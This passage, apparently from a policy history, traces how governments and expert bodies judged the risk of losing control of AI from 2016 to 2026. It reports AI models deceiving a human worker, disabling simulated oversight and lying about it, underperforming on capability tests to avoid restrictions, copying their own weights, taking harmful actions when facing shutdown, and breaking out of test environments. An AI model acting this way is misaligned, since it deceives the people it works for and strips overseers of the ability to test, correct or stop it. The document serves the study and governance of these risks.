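JASON's main argument was that the fears concerned AGI, a small research area that had made little progress, while the recent successes came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning had transformed image and speech recognition without producing machines that set their own goals. JASON cited a 1997 prediction in *The New York Times* that when a computer beat a human champion at the board game Go, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016 by combining neural networks with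 a massive search through possible moves, but it could only play Go. JASON added that even autonomous weapons were no step towards AGI, because "autonomous" there means only that a machine follows complicated rules without supervision.

The weak point in JASON's argument is its assumption that general ability would have to come from the small field of AGI research. JASON's own report gave reason to doubt this. It includes a street scene in which a man plays the accordion, and JASON asked whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag. No machine of the time could discuss that question, but JASON allowed that deep learning might one day do so plausibly, given a large enough set of data about human activity. JASON also found that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI.

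On verification, JASON agreed with the people it had called uninformed. It wrote that deep networks were immature in reliability, accountability and resistance to attack, and that people had very little intuition about how the networks would fail. It advised the department to invest in making AI a proper engineering discipline and to keep its spending on AGI modest.

### The European Parliament removes a sentence

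The European Parliament's legal affairs committee was working on the narrower question of who should be liable when a robot causes damage. But *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, contained one of the starkest official statements about loss of control up to that time. It said that if people did not prepare, AI might challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps humanity's ability to ensure its own survival.

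Some members wanted to delete the passage. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* records that Kallas, a liberal who later became prime minister of Estonia, proposed a committee amendment to remove it. The version the European Parliament adopted in February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, kept only the beginning of the sentence.

| Passage | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
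|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellect | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| What might follow | A challenge to human control, self-determination and survival | Nothing stated |
| Whom Asimov's laws address | Designers, producers and operators, unless robots become self-aware | Designers, producers and operators, including those of self-learning robots |

The treatment of Asimov's laws also shifted from speculation about conscious robots to machines that companies were building. Both versions explain that the laws have to apply to people because nobody can convert them into machine code.

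Both versions also open with literary references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague, Čapek's robot and Pygmalion. The Pygmalion story differs from the others because the statue comes to life and marries its sculptor.

Parliament deleted its most dramatic reason for demanding human control, but it kept the demand. The adopted text calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", which is very close to the principle Burnham put forward in 2026. According to Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, the resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution was not a law, because Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose one.

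### A principle for self-improving systems

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Participants drew up a long list of proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One is that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Another is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts do not agree on them.

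The AAAI panel had asked how likely an intelligence explosion was. The Asilomar principle leaves that question aside and covers only what should happen if someone tries to build a self-improving system, so a person who thought the attempt would fail could still agree with it. This helps explain the 90% agreement, as does the fact that an organisation worried about AI had chosen the guests.

The principle doesn't define "strict" or specify who decides what qualifies. It also leaves unclear which systems it covers. A company whose engineers use AI to write part of the code for its next model might say that it has not designed a system to improve itself, even if the effect is similar.

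In 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a resolution that Kevin Kiley, a Republican assembly member, introduced. The resolution imposed no duties, but with it the home state of many leading AI companies formally agreed that self-improving AI needs strict control, six years before its legislators passed a detailed bill on the most capable models.

### Judging the sceptics by what they knew

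The sceptics were right that the AI of their time posed no such danger. AlphaGo, for example, had no goals outside the game of Go and no means of pursuing any. The sceptics also had good reason to distrust confident predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be the best chess player within ten years, but it took forty. The White House council cited a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, which found that forecasters usually expected general AI in about 20 years, regardless of when they made the forecast.

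But a record of bad forecasts is a reason for wide uncertainty, so it can't support a firm claim that something is decades off. An early test of that claim came in 2020, when the company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained simply to continue text. From a few examples in its instructions, and with no further training, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. It was unreliable at all of these and a long way from general AI. Still, it was a clear case of transfer learning and of one method doing the work of several, both of which the council had listed as signs to watch for less than four years earlier. OpenAI achieved this by training a larger network on more data, much as JASON had thought possible for the tip bag.

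The sceptics' bigger mistake was to assume that an unlikely event needed no planning. The following figures are invented for illustration. If "very unlikely" means a 10% chance of general AI within 20 years, and general AI would bring a 5% chance of losing control, the risk is 0.5% over the 20 years. Spread evenly, that is a little over 0.1% in five years, which falls in the lowest row of the British likelihood scale. With a 40% chance of general AI, roughly in line with the survey, the risk is about 0.5% in five years, which falls in the next row up. The British risk matrix has a place for catastrophic risks in either row, so the sceptics' own view, put into numbers, would have justified a modest amount of planning.

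None of the official bodies attempted such a calculation. They called for research and identified real verification problems. But no report from these years named an official responsible for handling loss of control or described what a government should do if it began.

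## How governments came to name the risk, 2021–2024

In September 2021 the UK government said in one sentence of its *National AI Strategy* that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means misaligned, which is a possible cause of losing control, but the sentence describes the result only as "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world.

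Ministers also told the Office for AI, a small policy unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, including a review of how much technical expertise the government had. They promised to monitor AI progress more closely, much as the White House council had recommended for the United States in 2016. They did not set a deadline or describe an event to prepare for.

For the next eighteen months the sentence had little visible effect. In a July 2022 paper, the British government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In a March 2023 white paper, the government called specific rules for large language models premature. That spring it also announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and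 adopt such models.

### The warnings of 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam that its predecessor had failed. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it could not. But in one exercise, with some help from the testers, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

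On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

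Geoffrey Hinton, whose team's image-recognition program had set off the deep learning boom in 2012, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer believed machines would take 30 to 50 years or even longer to overtake people. In July Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had revised his estimate in a similar way. Both men had changed their minds about how soon the question would matter, though neither had a new experiment showing that people would lose control. Their standing in the field made it hard for officials to dismiss their concerns as science fiction.

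Between those two warnings, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not mention loss of control, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to make a virus could also have signed it.

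### What demonstrably influenced officials

Some of the influence is documented. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. (A House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018, but it thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence.) Sunak announced the summit in June and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which then turned to safety.

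Sunak had already encountered the idea when the extinction statement came out six days after that meeting, but the statement gave him wording for it. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". The Herald reports that he then quoted the statement in full. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe.

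Sunak also chose existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters, according to ITPro Today.

Other explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly timing. GPT-4 probably mattered a great deal, yet the public record does not show which of its abilities impressed which officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that people trained through this effort found jobs in the federal government and elsewhere. This shows that the effort gained access to government, but not that any particular policy would have been different without the money.

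### Four texts in one week

Between 26 October and 1 November 2023, governments issued four documents that touched on control. The UK government's science office released a discussion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order, and the G7 countries released the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. On 1 November the UK government published the summit's communiqué, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*.

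| Document | Wording | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| British science paper | "Loss of human control and oversight" | Nothing |
| US executive order | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Developers of very large models had to report to the government |
| G7 code | "self-replicating" or "training other models" | Nothing binding; companies could volunteer to test for it |
| Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control" | States promised to cooperate and meet again |

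The science office's paper was the bluntest of the four but carried the least authority, because the office labelled it "not a statement of government policy". It drew on more than 50 experts and listed eight categories of future risk. One was a loss of control after which an autonomous model takes harmful actions, and another was reliance on AI "which cannot subsequently be unpicked". These are close to the active and passive forms of loss of control.

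The science office found too little evidence to rule out extinction, but added that many experts thought it highly unlikely. To cause it, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over something critical such as weapons or finance, and avoid being switched off. Those experts could cite AutoGPT, an early AI agent, which the office noted frequently got stuck in a loop.

The American order was the only one of the four with legal force. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" by their ability at dangerous tasks, and gave three examples: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The drafters did not specify who does the evading in the third example. If they meant the model, they were describing active loss of control,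 but the phrase would also fit a criminal who uses a model to hide from the police.

Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests, including tests for "self-replication or propagation". Until officials set a better threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The reporting rules would alert the government to the largest projects but gave it no power to stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January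 2025, his first day back in office.

The G7 came closest to Good's argument when it asked companies, in its code, to "devote attention", as appropriate, to the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. It listed this risk among several others, such as bias and privacy, without explaining what harm it had in mind. Developers were also already using models to produce training data for other models, which the British science office called a possible first step towards self-improvement. The code doesn't distinguish this everyday practice from a system that designs its successor unsupervised. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, therefore seems to have gone too far in reading the item as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. G7 leaders welcomed the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023),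 but it remained voluntary guidance.

### Bletchley and the founding of AISI

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that substantial risks might arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is weaker than what Sunak had said a week earlier. An "issue of control" might be a system that nobody can stop, or a chatbot that ignores an instruction. The drafters may have kept the wording vague to get countries to sign. China did sign, and Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less.

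The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ with national circumstances. They also agreed to support a research network and meet again in 2024. Separately, they set up an expert panel whose work became the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Quartz, the summit never aimed to produce binding rules.

Before the summit, campaigners wrote in *Taking control* (2023) that they would consider it adequate only if governments acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit the further growth of AI models. The summit did not meet that standard. Fortune (2023) described the declaration as a decent snapshot of what the signatories understood, after a flurry of lobbying. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), was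 more favourable, calling the summit a substantive contribution to governance. Both judgements are fair. The declaration imposed no restrictions, but it made the subject respectable for diplomats whose governments had never discussed it.

The most durable result was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak created from the taskforce in November 2023 to test models and "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". He had complained that only the companies were testing frontier models, and said governments should not let them mark "their own homework". The £100 million originally meant for building and adopting AI now funded the institute's work. Leading companies agreed to give deeper access to their models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said the institute moved as fast as a technology start-up. However, it depended on the companies' goodwill, because no law required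 them to give it access or act on its findings.

### Seoul, Washington and Paris

At the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below that point, and refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not. This was the first time so many developers had agreed that there were systems they should not build. But oversight was again left largely to the companies, since each chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it.

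Ministers at Seoul were also more specific than the Bletchley signatories. In a separate statement, they described severe risks from models that might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. China, one of the two countries that mattered most, had signed at Bletchley but did not join the Seoul declaration.

In late 2022, the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's report, *Defense in Depth* (March 2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of AI companies. It identified weaponisation and loss of control as the two main dangers, and warned that in the worst case they could threaten human extinction. Gladstone recommended that Congress make it illegal to train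 models above a certain level of computing power without a licence, and create an agency to enforce this. The report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not adopt the plan. The commission shows that part of the US government wanted advice on the subject before the open letters appeared, but the report is weak evidence of what the government believed.

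The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, showed how limited the agreement was. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement was mostly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings but had no equivalent of Bletchley's sentence on catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

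The British government gave a different reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, which is possible but unproven. By its own account, Britain rejected the statement for covering too little of the risk, and Vance's objection was nearly the opposite. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier but would not sign the successor text, and the United States, home to the leading companies, no longer wanted the discussion to be about safety.

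### Did the warnings serve the industry?

Critics had objected to the theme from the start. One charge was that large companies promoted it for profit. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, with AI executives, who draw attention to harms that have not happened yet. On this account, politicians in 2023 were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, while the European Union's AI Act threatened profits. Talk of the end of civilisation made such problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. Kayser-Bril points out that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause; Musk was setting up his own AI company at the time.

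The Nation adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threatened to withdraw from the European Union over its planned law while proposing a system in which only firms with enough money for safety work could develop AI. Such a system would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. The argument persists in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, which observes that companies still warn of catastrophe while speeding up deployment.

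The usual reply is that an industry would be foolish to invent a story that its product might kill everyone, because the obvious response would be to ban it. Kayser-Bril concedes that the nuclear industry never tried anything similar. The story also didn't start with the companies. Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak. In 2016 the White House council described the possibility of human extinction, if only to set it aside, although Kayser-Bril claims that official documents such as the US government's of that year never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The British sentence of 2021 also came well before the supposed campaign.

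The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger than the evidence that it had an effect. The British science office warned that many experts who predicted imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it, and that the need for investment was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and private. This is a good reason to discount companies' statements about how powerful their next model will be. A law professor writing in Undark thinks that most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere but that there were other motives too, and both can be true.

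If the warnings were meant to escape regulation, the results were mixed at best. Britain chose light regulation before the warnings, and by February 2024 its government had accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models. The American order imposed its reporting duties on the largest developers and spared small ones, which makes protecting incumbents an unlikely aim. European legislators added duties for the most powerful models to the AI Act during 2023. The critics can answer that companies wanted weak rules in some places and strict ones in others, which may be true but is hard to test because it fits both outcomes.

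### Did they distract from present harms?

A separate objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that officials and newspapers have limited time, so attention to a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less for other problems. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on immediate problems, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. The paper also argues that rich countries choose which fears count, while people in poorer ones already live with disinformation. Even at the time of the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called in a London speech for action on "the full spectrum"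 of risks.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the point more moderately in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but think extreme positions about superintelligence rest on weak analysis and make it harder to govern AI well.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to *Nature*, defends paying attention to the larger danger. Its title suggests the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This principle justifies looking into a risk but doesn't establish how much attention the risk deserves. Without some minimum of evidence, it would also apply to every catastrophe anyone can imagine.

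Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threat made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, and in every group that concern stayed higher than concern about extinction.

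One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such effect. So the simple version of the objection, that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about bias, looks wrong. But the participants only answered questions straight after reading headlines, and the more serious version of the objection is about people who have to divide budgets or draft bills.

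Only a handful of cases bear on the critics' claim that attention to graver risks displaces work on present harms. Biden's order covered both, dealing with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as self-replication. AISI's first £100 million came from a programme to promote AI, not from work on bias. The critics' best example came in February 2025, when the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Graver risks did displace a present harm there, although they included crime and cyber attacks as well as loss of control.

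### The influence of fiction

Finally, critics argue that the theme owed its influence to films. Kayser-Bril thinks executives relied more on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, and that politicians found such images easier to grasp than statistical bias. One participant in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

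Politicians used images from science fiction. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that before signing the executive order the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed also described months of briefings, so the film was probably not decisive.

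The strength of Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals does not depend on fiction, but fiction may have affected which kind of loss of control officials noticed. Of the four texts from the autumn of 2023, only the science office's paper listed irreversible over-reliance as a risk. The American order and the G7 code described systems that deceive people or copy themselves, which is closer to Čapek than to Butler. Over-reliance is hard to dramatise, but it is the form of the risk closest to what the critics wanted governments to discuss, because it begins with automated decisions that nobody checks.

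## How expert bodies have judged the likelihood and the evidence, 2024–2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 did not say how likely a loss of control was. They commissioned a scientific assessment, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since then, and none of its editions has given a probability either. Other groups have measured what AI systems can do, evaluated the experiments, or asked people to estimate the probability. Their findings are hard to compare, partly because they use different definitions.

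### The international assessment

The first version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in May 2024 and drew on 75 experts, including its international advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, and AISI hosted the secretariat. The panel's American member came from the Commerce Department. By 2026 more than 100 experts were taking part, but the United States was not on the published list of nominating countries, which included China.

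The 2024 text said that loss of control could become a risk as AI improved, and that researchers debated how likely it was. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Much of this depends on what people do, so even a perfect understanding of AI systems would not settle the debate.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes three views among experts. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The report's summary of the risk does not say how many experts held each view. It records "modest" progress since May 2024 towards the abilities a system would need to undermine control.

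AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so Bengio's team added a short update in October 2025. The update highlighted models that seemed to recognise when they were being tested and behave differently, though most of the evidence came from laboratories.

The January 2025 edition listed a system's ability to undermine control and its use of that ability as the two key requirements for loss of control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a third, opportunity, which depends on where people deploy the system. The addition is useful because people control opportunity most directly, by deciding which accounts, tools and networks a system can reach.

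They judged that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but the evidence was mixed. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers set in training) to a new server. But agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies require.

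An escape would need many of these abilities to work together over a long period. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten steps and a single failure ends the attempt. A system that manages each step 70% of the time would succeed in about 3% of attempts, and at 95% it would succeed in about 60%. A system can therefore look harmless overall until its reliability at each step is already quite high.

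The verdict is also dated, because Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, though by the laxer standard of succeeding half the time. In the summer of 2026, several agents also broke out of test environments and acted on real systems.

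The 2026 edition describes the disagreement more briefly. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. The edition no longer separately mentions experts who expect loss of control to happen, but nothing in the text suggests that they changed their minds.

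Bengio has expressed greater concern than the assessment he chairs, which carries a disclaimer that it need not represent his views. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that if companies build the general AI they have planned, there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which humanity's future is in peril. They argued that such an outcome was severe enough to worry about, but did not claim that it was probable.

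### Scientists' statements and AISI's measurements

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have issued much blunter statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Venice that September, they warned that a loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. These statements show what the participants were willing to endorse, but they don't estimate likelihood and contain little discussion of the evidence.

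*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a separate series of meetings in Singapore, covers both passive and active loss of control. It repeats the international assessment's finding that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and describes current AI abilities as insufficient to cause it.

For the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) worked with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They call behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. They want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or aims.

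Casper and Mindermann also point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. This would be a passive loss of control, and it would happen at the companies best placed to notice an active loss of control.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes measurements repeated over time, which the statements lack. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI thought an attempt under real conditions was unlikely to succeed, and had not seen a model try without prompting. Models could also hide their abilities when testers told them to, but AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because testers would not notice a model that hid its abilities well.

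The agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than it would be if their memberships did not overlap. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have all had roles in the international assessment, sat on the Singapore steering committee and taken part in the Dialogues.

### Nineteen studies, graded

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, so the quality of those experiments matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies. They considered only active loss of control that no human intends. Their definition is less demanding than the international assessment's because it covers any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if control would be easy to regain.

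They drew on earlier writing to identify eight properties that would make AI more likely to escape control, then judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A driving test in an empty car park, for example, may measure steering skill, but it leaves out motorways and doesn't show how the driver would cope with rush hour.

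Three members of the team independently scored each kind of validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority usually decided the score. A single "insufficient" made a study's finding "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores made it "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the evidence. Fewer than two made it "weakly" plausible or implausible. Some studies addressed several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 ratings. The team also checked how stricter or more lenient scoring would change the results.

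| Property | Ratings | Verdict | If stricter | If more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
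| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, and goal misgeneralisation is the error the coin-collecting agent made. The overall verdict, which summarises the table, is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". No study scored "reasonable" for external validity, mainly because the experiments were so artificial.

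One of the 19 was an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2025. They put 16 models into simulated crises in which a model faced shutdown and could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Models from several developers took the harmful action. Uuk and colleagues considered this a reasonable test of agency, the ability to plan and act independently. They trusted it less as a test of self-preservation, because the scenario offered no harmless way to reach the goal and a model might just have been solving the puzzle it was given. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival. The three raters each gave a different score for whether the experiment really measured deception, the only complete split among 75 scores.

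The raters were unanimous on 60% of the scores. That sounds high, but nearly four-fifths of all their ratings were "cautionary", so they would often have agreed by luck. From the published scores, two raters picked at random agreed about 73% of the time, and raters scoring blindly in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time. The raters therefore covered only about a quarter of the distance from luck to perfect agreement:

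(0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.25

Uuk and colleagues report 0.24 on this measure, and 0.67 on another that suits lopsided scores better. Most disagreements were by a single step.

All three raters have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Their verdict was still "weakly plausible", although both facts might be expected to make it more alarming.

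Deception has the broadest support. Four of its seven ratings were weakly plausible, two were speculative and one counted against it. But in most of the experiments, researchers told the model to pursue a goal that called for deception, or strongly nudged it towards deception. It remains unclear whether a model would deceive people without such encouragement. Uuk and colleagues cite Summerfield and colleagues, who compare this kind of research with the ape language studies of the 1970s. The lesson of those studies was that researchers can easily read human-like reasoning into behaviour with a simpler cause.

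The two studies of replication contradict each other. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help, while Black and colleagues at AISI found that models still fell short on some of the necessary skills. Under the rules, such conflicting evidence counts as "speculative". But the AISI study tested models from early 2025, and AISI's figures were rising steeply.

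The verdict on situational awareness seems to conflict with the international assessment, which reports that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues object that a model may recognise a published test from its training data without knowing anything about its own situation. The best-designed of the 19 studies, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed at tasks that required such knowledge. The distinction matters for understanding models but probably less for testing them, since a test result is just as misleading to developers if the model behaves well only because it remembers the test.

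### Why "weakly plausible" is not a probability

The verdict is about the strength of the evidence, and weak evidence is compatible with either a high or a low chance of losing control over AI. A blurred scan, for example, gives a doctor only weak evidence of a tumour, but it does not mean the patient is probably healthy.

Nobody can calculate a probability from the eight verdicts either, because there is no tested model of how the properties combine. Suppose a loss of control needed all eight and each had a 50% chance of appearing. The chance of getting all eight would be about 0.4% if they were independent and 50% if they always appeared together. Some of them probably do appear together, since faking test results would be hard for a model that cannot tell it is being tested.

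Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and judged systems available up to the middle of that year, which they describe as a generation behind the frontier. The models of late 2026 can probably do what those systems could, but a 2025 system's failure at a task is little evidence that the newer models would fail too.

Better evidence may also be impossible to get responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try. Governments that wait for a verdict of "highly plausible" might therefore not get one until a model has actually escaped.

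### METR on Anthropic's risk report

METR grew out of the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

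METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company that can show its safeguards work has some grounds for confidence in its next model as well. But a low risk rating based on a model's limited capabilities may not last, because the company is spending billions of dollars to increase them. The international assessment's February 2026 verdict also depends on limited capabilities, so it may not last either.

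### A survey of American security experts

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked people to estimate the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The median estimate was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

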